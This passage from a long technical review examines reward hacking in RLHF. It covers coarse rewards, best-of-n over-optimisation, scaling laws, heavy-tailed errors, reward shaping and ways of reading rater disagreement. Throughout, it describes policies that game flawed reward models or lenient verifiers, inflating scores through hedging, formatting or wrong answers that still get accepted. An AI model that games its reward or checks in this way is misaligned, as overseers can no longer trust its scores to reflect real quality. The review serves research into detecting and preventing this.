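| Best answer 60% of the time, worst answer 40% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Middle answer every time | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training on the coarse reward would favour the second policy, although the first is better. The researchers give a similar example of a cleaning robot. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a simplified reward of 1 for each room is safe for a robot that only chooses which rooms to clean. If the kitchen is worth 3, the simplified reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined.

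The first case is possible because the robot has only eight options. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour. They acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a disagreement between any two policies, even if the loss is tiny or training is unlikely to move from one to the other. A hackable reward also need not lead to hacking in practice. They suggest a weaker standard that ignores small losses.

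By that weaker standard, small errors look less dangerous. If every score is within δ of the answer's true value, a change that raises the average score can lower the average true value by at most 2δ. Serious harm therefore requires a large error somewhere, or an algorithm that doesn't maximise the average score. GRPO doesn't maximise it when it divides by the spread of the scores, so it can accept a real loss on prompts with widely spread scores for a trivial gain on prompts with close ones. Small errors can also add up within an answer. If each use of "possibly" adds 0.1 to the score, thirty uses add 3.

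Grouping can interrupt this accumulation. A policy usually has to produce slightly hedged answers before it produces heavily hedged ones. If an answer with one extra "possibly" always lands in the same group as the others, it gets the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the extra hedge. This works only while the groups are wide enough to cover the spurious differences and narrow enough to separate better answers from worse ones.

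The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same score. In an experiment with right-or-wrong rewards, *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of training samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent as a 7-billion-parameter model improved, and the model's accuracy levelled off.

Coarse rewards also don't correct for answers placed in the wrong group. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train policies against an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. Over 20 rounds, the share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. Both trends appeared in all five repetitions.

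## The view that reward hacking happens at the top of the score range

Optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores, so a reward model's mistakes about those answers should do the most damage. On this view, how a reward model ranks mediocre answers hardly matters, because a well-optimised policy rarely gives them. There are two reasons to doubt that the highest-scoring answers are really the best. Outstanding answers are rare in training data, so the reward model has few comparisons from which to learn about them. Picking the highest score also selects for errors, since an answer may be at the top because the reward model overrates it.

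### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection shows how strong this effect can be. If an answer's score is expressed as a percentile, from 0 to 1, among all the answers the policy might give, the highest-scoring of n random answers falls below percentile u with probability uⁿ. Its average percentile is n/(n + 1).

With n = 100, the chosen answer is at the 99th percentile on average. It is in the top 1 per cent of the range 63 per cent of the time and in the top 5 per cent 99.4 per cent of the time. If the reward model ranked everything below the 90th percentile at random, the choice would change only when all 100 answers fell below the 90th percentile, or about once in 38,000 prompts. The argument depends on strong selection, because with n = 4 the chosen answer comes from below the 90th percentile 66 per cent of the time.

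The chosen answer's win rate against a fresh random answer, as judged by the reward model, is also n/(n + 1). *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that this win rate approaches 100 per cent as n grows, even though the loss in true quality can grow roughly in proportion to √n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a condition for the n at which true quality peaks. Suppose, for example, that the true quality of an answer at score percentile u is u − 0.5u²⁰. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 89th percentile and falls after that, and the highest-scoring answers are no better than the median one. If the highest-scoring of n answers is chosen, its average quality is n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20).

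| n | Average score percentile | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 89 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 94 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.51 |

A developer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement, although quality peaks at n = 8.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

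Let d be the square root of the policy's drift from its starting point, where drift is the D_KL of the training objective, measured in units called nats. For best-of-n, the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats when n = 100. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

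Simple noise can't explain the fall. If each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, a higher score always means higher expected quality. The share of each gain in score that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, however strong the selection. A style bonus that varies independently of quality in the same way would also reduce the gain in quality without turning it into a loss. The decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows among the highest scores.

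The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that quality still rose and then fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling, but it kept rising when the researchers subtracted a penalty from the scores of atypical answers. This suggests more directly that the harmful errors are concentrated in unusual answers.

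Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the drift, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term reflects the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data say nothing about any other answer, so the policy cannot expect to beat the best of those 2M.

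They tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. R² was still about 0.95 to 0.96 when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent, so collecting more ordinary pairs improves the peak only slowly.

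The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so it doesn't account for a stylistic cue that thousands of answers share. The good fit therefore doesn't show that such cues are harmless.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make the most explicit case for the top of the range. They assume that true quality and score are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the score is a fixed function f of true quality. The fully optimised policy's average win rate against the original is then

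∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of answers with score u, and β is again the strength of the penalty on drift. The factor e^(u/β) gives high-scoring answers more weight, and increasingly so as β shrinks. The table applies the formula to a perfect reward model and to two models that reverse the ranking within half of the range.

| β | Drift (nats) | Weight on the top tenth | Win rate, perfect ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
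|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15% | 58.2% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 63% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | over 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 51.0% |

When optimisation is weak, errors in the top and bottom halves of the score range reduce the gain by about the same amount. When it is strong, errors in the bottom half have almost no effect, while errors in the top half cancel nearly all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking only the top 10 per cent correctly is enough for nearly optimal results at moderate drift.

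In this model, the score is a fixed function of quality, so equally good answers always receive the same score. This rules out oversensitivity, the flaw central to the opposing account. The formula can be used to compare errors at the top with errors at the bottom, but not with score gaps between equally good answers.

The experiment used rubrics, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between two answers. These were either "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last version used great answers from a wider set of models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. They also checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on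 pairs of answers from the strong model and on pairs from the weak base model.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

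The second and third rows are the most informative. Refinement with a great pair instead of a good one improved accuracy on strong pairs and slightly reduced it on weak pairs, but the policy still improved. The last row fits less well because win rates rose while accuracy on strong pairs fell. However, a difference of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts could easily be chance. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains for much longer.

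Accuracy on strong pairs is below 50 per cent because ties count as errors, so some of the improvement may come from breaking ties. Both answers in a strong pair come from the same model, and many such pairs are probably close in quality. A rubric that separates excellent answers from great ones therefore captures small differences correctly, at least near the top of the score range.

### Errors with heavy tails

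How much the top of the score range matters also depends on how extreme the errors there can be. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty on drift offers little protection against heavy-tailed scores.

The proof uses a policy that behaves normally but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above t is 1/t². A policy that scores about 10,000 once in every 1,000 answers raises its average by 10 but drifts by only about 0.01 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 50 nats of drift. When heavy tails in the scores come from errors, the average score can rise without limit while true quality stays at its starting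 level. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality by any amount, provided that quality has no upper limit.

In the heavy-tailed case, intermediate margins hardly matter, because a few answers with extremely high scores dominate the average. With light tails, the policy has to change most of its answers to raise the average, so the scores of ordinary answers matter.

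Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that search can find meaningless text that leading reward models score above good answers. Such text matters in training only if the policy can reach it. Kwa and colleagues calculated that giving the highest-scoring text they found in 1 per cent of answers would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.026. They warn that future reward models may have heavier tails and that errors are probably not independent of quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

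### Rewards with a ceiling

A bounded reward rules out heavy tails altogether. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer from the starting policy. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this is the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. The reward rises by 0.23 as an answer goes from level with the reference to one point above it, but only by 0.01 between four and five points above. The method thus keeps intermediate margins over the reference and flattens large ones. Grouping scores, by contrast, removes small gaps wherever they occur. If small gaps were the main cause of hacking, a reward that is steepest in the middle should offer little protection.

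The sigmoid reward greatly reduced hacking when Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. The policy's length-controlled win rate against the model it started from fell to 0.1 per cent with unshaped scores, but was 70.8 per cent with the sigmoid reward. Capping the scores also reduced hacking.

Other results from the same study make it less clear that flattening the top was responsible. Rescaling scores linearly between the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0 per cent, which is almost as good, although it doesn't compress the top more than the middle. Fu and colleagues also found that large rewards made the critic unstable, and that the benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Some of the apparent protection from hacking may therefore come from numerical stability. GRPO also divides by the spread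 of the rewards, which would undo much of the flattening on prompts where all the answers score far above the reference.

Limiting extreme scores doesn't always work either. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average still resulted in a win rate of zero, perhaps because the limits rose along with the scores. Clipping also failed in one condition of the hedging experiment in *Discretizing Reward Models*, as we would expect if damaging gaps also occurred away from the extremes.

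### Why nearly equal scores teach slowly

Flattening gaps has a cost wherever it is done. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores among the policy's own answers to a prompt, which equals half the average squared gap between two random answers. If the scores barely differ, the training objective is almost flat. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

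variance^(−1/3),

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold.

To test this, they used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several proxies. One proxy was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, which kept the ranking perfect but reduced the variance to 0.11. Proxies with variances between 0.31 and 0.63 ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's answer pairs correctly, yet they raised the true reward faster than the squeezed version did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a measure that combined the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and in longer runs the true reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell.

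The result is evidence against erasing small differences, and *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) cites it as a reason to widen margins during training. It doesn't apply to best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Consistent with this, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicted best-of-n performance, while RLHF results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

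*Discretizing Reward Models* replies that the source of the variance matters. The total splits into two parts:

variance = variance between quality classes + average variance within a class.

The first part trains the policy to give better answers, and the second trains it to prefer some equally good answers to others. Razin and colleagues' own data support the distinction. Of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Even if this reply is right, discretising scores may slow learning and lower a policy's peak ability.

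Scores can also bunch together at the top. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was accurate on a fixed test set but, late in training, gave almost identical rewards to the four answers in each group. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose rewards varied more produced the best policy. A ceiling on rewards thus prevents extreme scores from dominating, but it also weakens the signal that separates excellent answers from great ones. *Chasing the Tail* identifies that signal as the most valuable.

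### When a small gap decides the top rank

An error can be small and still occur at the top of the score range, because "small" describes the difference between two scores and "top" describes an answer's rank among the alternatives. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the best of 100 answers beats the second best by 0.36 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 2, that is a margin of 0.7, or a 67 per cent preference. The answer that best-of-100 selection returns therefore typically wins by an intermediate margin, and a bonus of 0.6 for bullet points could easily change which answer wins.

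Training repeats this selection. Answers that were once in the top 1 per cent become typical, and the next updates depend on the gaps between their scores. Small, consistent gaps could move a policy towards unusual answers, where the reward model has little data and makes much larger errors. The two accounts would then describe an early and a late stage of the same process. Errors about close pairs may also contribute to the errors at the top of the score range, since *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes easily hacked peaks in the score to overconfidence on noisy preference data.

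Over-optimisation curves can't show whether reward hacking starts at small margins or at the top of the score range, because they average over all the answers at each level of optimisation. To find out, researchers could save the policy at regular intervals during training, pair its answers with one another and with earlier ones, and have people judge the pairs without seeing the scores. They would then compare the judgements with the scores, binned by margin, at each interval. If reward hacking starts at small margins, then from the first steps the higher-scoring answers in pairs with small and intermediate margins should win less often than the margins imply, with the same features favoured each time. If it starts at the top of the range, those pairs should stay well calibrated until scores exceed the original policy's range, and the first serious errors should appear at large margins between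 new answers and old ones.

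## Whether the three readings can be told apart

Suppose a reward model scores answer A 0.405 higher than answer B, which implies that 60 per cent of raters would pick A. Every rater might be unsure and pick A 60 per cent of the time. Or 60 per cent of raters might always pick A while the rest always pick B. Or the answers might be equally good, and A's bullet points might account for the whole margin. The margin is the same in all three cases, so only further data can separate them.

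Agreement between different raters can't show whether individuals are unsure or belong to fixed camps. If 60 per cent of judgements favour A, the probability that two raters both pick A or both pick B is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in either case, because two people drawn at random from the camps vote like two tosses of a weighted coin. Having the same person judge the pair again distinguishes the two cases, because an unsure rater repeats the earlier choice 52 per cent of the time, while a member of a camp always does.

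| Situation | Share who pick A | Two different raters agree | One rater repeats the earlier choice | Margin with the style equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater is unsure | 60% | 52% | 52% | 0.405 |
| Two fixed camps | 60% | 52% | 100% | 0.405 |
| Raters and reward model both favour the style | 60% | 52% | 52% to 100% | 0 |
| Only the reward model favours the style | 50% | 50% | 50% to 100% | 0 |

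The top two rows assume that people respond to the substance of the answers. If raters themselves like bullet points, their votes look like those of unsure raters when everyone has a weak liking, and like those of fixed camps when some people have a strong one. If only the reward model scores bullet points higher, people split evenly and the predicted 60 per cent is wrong. On a single pair, it would take about 190 raters to have an 80 per cent chance of telling 50 from 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

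### Asking the same person twice

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove exactly what votes can establish about a pair. They code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and use three quantities:

- μ is the average choice, which is 0.2 in the example.
- τ is the variance between raters, where each rater counts with their own average choice.
- α is the share of responses that would be ties or abstentions if the form allowed them.

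They assume that people who have to choose settle hidden ties with a fair coin. One forced choice from each of many anonymous raters then determines μ, but α and τ can take any non-negative values with

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

In the example, α could be anything from 0 to 0.8 and τ anything from 0 to 0.96. τ is 0 if the raters are unsure and 0.96 if they are split into fixed camps. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not narrow either range.

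Repeat ratings determine τ, because

P(two different raters disagree) − P(one rater disagrees with the earlier choice) = τ/2.

For fixed camps the difference is 0.48 − 0 = 0.48, and for unsure raters it is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Repeats can't detect hidden ties, because someone who would call the answers equal 80 per cent of the time and otherwise pick A is as inconsistent as someone who picks A 60 per cent of the time. A tie option measures α directly, so telling the three readings apart takes both repeats and a tie option.

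Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary votes and up to 64 repeat ratings per question. Even with 64 repeats, the estimate of τ in the 60 per cent example would have a standard error of about 0.13. That is small enough to easily distinguish a τ of 0.96 from 0, but too large to distinguish mild disagreement from none.

Researchers can interpret intermediate margins using averages over many pairs, without a verdict on each one. They could take 1,000 pairs with margins near 0.4, have two people judge each pair, and ask one of the two again later. These 3,000 judgements would give the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer, with a standard error of about 0.02.

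Existing data are rarely enough to tell the three readings apart. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes may be on different pairs.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to one of their own past queries. One answer was written with access to stored facts about them and the other without. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. They chose the same answer again in 73.9 per cent of the 46 pairs where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6 per cent of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance.

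A rater with a steady 80 per cent chance of picking one answer would repeat the choice 68 per cent of the time. Individual raters therefore seem considerably uncertain, though some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The data can't show how much stable disagreement there also is between raters, because each rater judged answers to their own queries and no pair had a second rater.

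Repeat ratings can also mislead. Raters who remember their first choice may repeat it out of habit, which looks like conviction. A rater who settles every tie by picking the first answer looks like a member of a group with fixed preferences, unless the second session reverses the order of the answers. Raters can also give the same rating twice because they overlooked the same error both times, rather than because of their taste.

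Near-repeats are easier to find in existing data but harder to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) counts an inconsistency when one annotator's scores for two semantically similar items differ by at least 15 points, and finds that typical annotators are routinely inconsistent by this measure. Some of these score differences may be reasonable responses to small differences between the items.

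### Several raters per answer

Having many people judge each pair gives a better estimate of the vote share. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how many people are needed. They had 94 people rate chatbot answers to 100 prompts, two answers per prompt, on a slider from 1 to 100. About nine people read and rated each answer, and about nine others rated it after hearing a synthetic voice speak it.

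The reliability of a single rater, ρ, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. It was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. Averaging k raters raises reliability to

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is about 0.74 for nine people reading text. By the usual conventions, three or four raters give moderate reliability. Most preference datasets have fewer.

The researchers also collected ratings from GPT-4o. People agreed more with one another on prompts where GPT-4o's average ratings for the two answers were further apart, with rank correlations of 0.38 for text and 0.23 for speech. Ratings from models in two other families showed the same pattern. On prompts with the widest gaps between AI ratings, one person's ratings favoured the same answer as the whole panel's 76 to 78 per cent of the time. On prompts with the narrowest gaps, they did so 49 to 52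 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

This fits the idea that people can't reliably rank pairs with small score gaps, but it doesn't show why. If everyone rates both answers at about 70, the average ratings are equal and reliability is close to zero. The same is true if half the raters give A 90 and B 50 and the other half do the reverse. Broukhim and colleagues had each participant rate both answers, so their raw data could show how often individuals had large and opposite preferences. The AI ratings came from general models prompted to grade answers, so the result may not carry over to reward-model margins.

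### Equalising the style

A counterfactual rewrite tests directly for a style cue. Researchers put both answers into the same format without changing the content, then score them again. If a margin of 0.405 falls to zero, the difference in format caused it.

That doesn't make the margin spurious, because people may like the format too, so they also need to judge both versions of the pair. The table shows four possible results, with the preference for A before and after the rewrite.

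| People | Reward model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% | Both respond to something other than the format |
| 60% → 50% | 60% → 50% | Both respond to the format |
| 50% → 50% | 60% → 50% | Only the reward model responds to the format |
| 60% → 60% | 60% → 50% | The reward model matched people's choices for a different reason |

A calibration check on the original pairs would not detect the problem in the last row. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closest to this design, because people and reward models judged the same rewritten pairs, but it did not compare margins.

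Rewriting the responses can also remove real disagreement. If raters split 60 to 40 because some firmly prefer longer responses and others firmly prefer shorter ones, matching the lengths eliminates both the split and the margin, even though the margin accurately reflected the vote. Repeat ratings of the original pair would reveal the two groups.

A rewrite tests only the features it changes. If the margin remains after bullet points are removed, tone could still explain it. Rewriting may also change the content by accident, and double rewrites only partly correct for this.

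*Same Words, Different Judgments* compares ratings of the same answers in text and speech, a counterfactual that changes the presentation but not the words. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Many of the answer pairs had close ratings, and agreement was higher among those with larger gaps. Longer answers got higher ratings in both forms, but the effect was about 40 per cent larger in text, so some of what people reward in a long answer apparently depends on seeing it on a page.

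### What judges notice and what they value

Raters who disagree may see different things in the answers, or see the same things and value them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes of disagreement for LLM judges. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and had 21 models pick a winner for each pair. The models also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, one attribute at a time and with the answers shown in both orders.

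Two judges agreed on which answer had more of an attribute 85.9 per cent of the time when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9 per cent when they chose the same winner. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 who gave consistent judgements of insight found answer A more insightful.

These averages leave out two judges with severe position bias and any attribute judgement that changed when the answers swapped places. That filter removes many uncertain judgements and so raises agreement. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes. When judges disagreed about the winner, they agreed on factual accuracy 64.2 per cent of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Perhaps judges differ in their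 ability to spot errors, or a judge that likes an answer overall also rates it as more accurate.

Cao and colleagues then fitted a weight for each attribute to each judge's choices:

P(judge j picks A) = σ(b_j + w_j · d_j),

where d_j lists the judge's attribute comparisons, w_j the weights and b_j a general lean towards A. The weights were stable, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99 when the researchers fitted them on separate halves of the data. They also differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61.

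We would expect raters with opposed tastes to have stable, differing weights. But raters who perceive the answers the same way can also pick different winners when the answers are close. If A is more insightful, B is more specific and a judge cares about both almost equally, the weighted sum is near zero and a tiny difference in weights changes the winner. The size of the sum could separate these cases, since large sums with opposite signs would indicate firm disagreement and small sums would indicate ambiguity.

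Changing only the weights raised the judges' average agreement with the sources' reference labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The best weights varied with the source. Preferred answers tended to be more verbose in one dataset and less verbose in another.

The human evidence is limited. The researchers hand-picked 21 cases on which AI judges disagreed and showed seven people only two or three attributes for each. The seven agreed on the winner in 57.6 per cent of comparisons and on attributes in 92.8 per cent.

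### A shared margin for a panel of judges

A panel of models is much cheaper than a panel of people. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use one to estimate how far to trust a majority verdict on a particular pair. Each judge assigns a probability to the verdict that A is better. Their model splits the log-odds of that probability into five parts:

logit(p_ijc) = a_j·q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε_ijc.

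- q_i is the item margin, the direction and strength of the preference that the panel shares on pair i.
- a_j is judge j's discrimination, or how strongly the judge responds to the shared margin. It is always positive.
- b_j is judge j's general bias towards the answer labelled A.
- δ_c is the average effect of a judging condition c, such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric.
- κ_jc is how far judge j's reaction to that condition differs from the average.
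- ε_ijc is the remaining noise.

The model multiplies the shared margin by a judge's discrimination, then adds the judge's bias. If the shared margin is 0.405, a judge with a discrimination of 1 and no bias has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A. With a discrimination of 3 and no bias, the chance is 77 per cent. With a discrimination of 1 and a bias of −0.6, it is 45 per cent. One judge's 60 per cent is therefore weak evidence of the shared margin until the other judges' responses make it possible to estimate that judge's discrimination and bias.

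Here each judge has a discrimination parameter. The item response models used to audit benchmarks instead assign one to each pair, so only they can represent a pair that separates good judges from bad ones unusually well or poorly.

Ba and colleagues fit the model without any correct labels. They predict each judge's probability from the other judges' responses to the same pair and calculate three warning signs. One is how close the average prediction is to 50 per cent. Another is cross-entropy, which is high when judges are uncertain or depart from their predictions. The third is how far changes in the judging conditions would move the predictions. They convert each sign to a percentile z and combine them as

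risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

Two of the five benchmarks have just one judging condition, so their scores use only the first two signs. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a wrong majority verdict has a higher risk score than a right one.

| Benchmark | Pairs or questions | Judges | Majority verdict wrong | Wrong in the lowest-risk half | AUROC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
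| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 17,325 | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 0.696 | 0.674 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 20,000 | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 0.732 | 0.728 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 28,084 | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 419 | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| LLMEval² (preferences) | 200 | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 0.632 | 0.603 |

The score narrowly beats the simpler measures on all five benchmarks, though the differences on the two smallest are well within the variation between trials. The advantage is larger where simple vote counts fail. Among items on which the same judges voted for each answer, the average AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.621 for the best alternative. In one Chatbot Arena pair, every judge preferred A and the human preferred B, and the method gave the judges' verdict a risk of 0.967.

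The model is less suited to explaining an intermediate margin. Because every a_j is positive, a stronger shared preference moves all the judges in the same direction. The model has no term for two camps with opposite tastes, so their preferences partly cancel in q_i and partly go into the noise. It also averages the effects of the judging conditions over all the pairs. A pair's third warning sign depends on the pair only through its shared margin, so it does not directly measure how much swapping the answers changed the verdict on that pair.

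A bias that all the judges share cannot be separated from q_i. Suppose 20 reward models each add 0.6 to the score of an answer with bullet points. If two answers are equally good but only one has bullet points, each model gives that one a 65 per cent chance of being preferred, and a majority vote favours it 20 to 0. Ba and colleagues call such false confidence "correlation collapse" and warn that a low risk score does not guarantee correctness when judges share errors.

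If the item parameters for a pair show that stronger models converge on one answer, that is some evidence that the pair isn't ambiguous. But the whole panel could share a mistake, which only outside evidence, such as human votes on rewritten answers, would expose.

### Uncertainty about the data and about the model

A reward model can also give a 60 per cent prediction because it has learned little about that kind of answer. Statisticians distinguish data uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty), which would remain however many examples the model was trained on, from model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty), which more examples would reduce. Ambiguity and rater disagreement are both data uncertainty, so even perfectly separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty would not distinguish ambiguity from disagreement.

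Several reward models try to separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, predict a distribution over human ratings of several attributes to represent data uncertainty, then train several such models and treat differences between them as model uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* makes the internal representation of an answer random to capture data uncertainty and the weights of the final layer random to capture model uncertainty.

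*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods of estimating model uncertainty. The simplest trains several scoring heads (small networks that turn the same internal representation into a score) and uses the standard deviation of an answer's scores, u, to put a range around the average. The range for the preference probability runs from

σ(r_A − r_B − β(u_A + u_B)) to σ(r_A − r_B + β(u_A + u_B)),

where β sets its width. With β = 1, a margin of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for each answer, the range is 45 to 73 per cent. If the standard deviations were 0.02, it would be 59 to 61 per cent. The prediction is 60 per cent both times, but only the narrow range suggests that the model has enough data to support it.

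No method was consistently best across datasets and model sizes. Starting from a model already trained to score answers mattered a great deal for methods that keep the underlying network fixed. Smaller models placed more of their predictions near 50 per cent on the same benchmark. The pairs and the people who judged them were the same, so some modest margins must reflect the limits of the model.

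*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found substantial variation among ten scoring heads trained on the same data. Constant offsets, which would cancel in a margin, did not explain the variation. But the ten heads shared one underlying network, and heads that share a network can easily make the same mistake. If bullet points won consistently in the training data, every head could learn the same bonus for them, and model uncertainty would be low. Both kinds of uncertainty can therefore be low even when the scores depend on a spurious cue.

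There is little evidence that these methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. Lou and colleagues report strong RewardBench results and find that predictions with low uncertainty are more reliable and lead to better-aligned policies. This shows that the estimates are useful, but not that they separate the two kinds, since either could make a prediction unreliable. *RewardUQ* also tests its ranges against RewardBench's answer key. It uses Bradley–Terry probabilities to represent all the data uncertainty, so it doesn't test whether people are unsure or divided.

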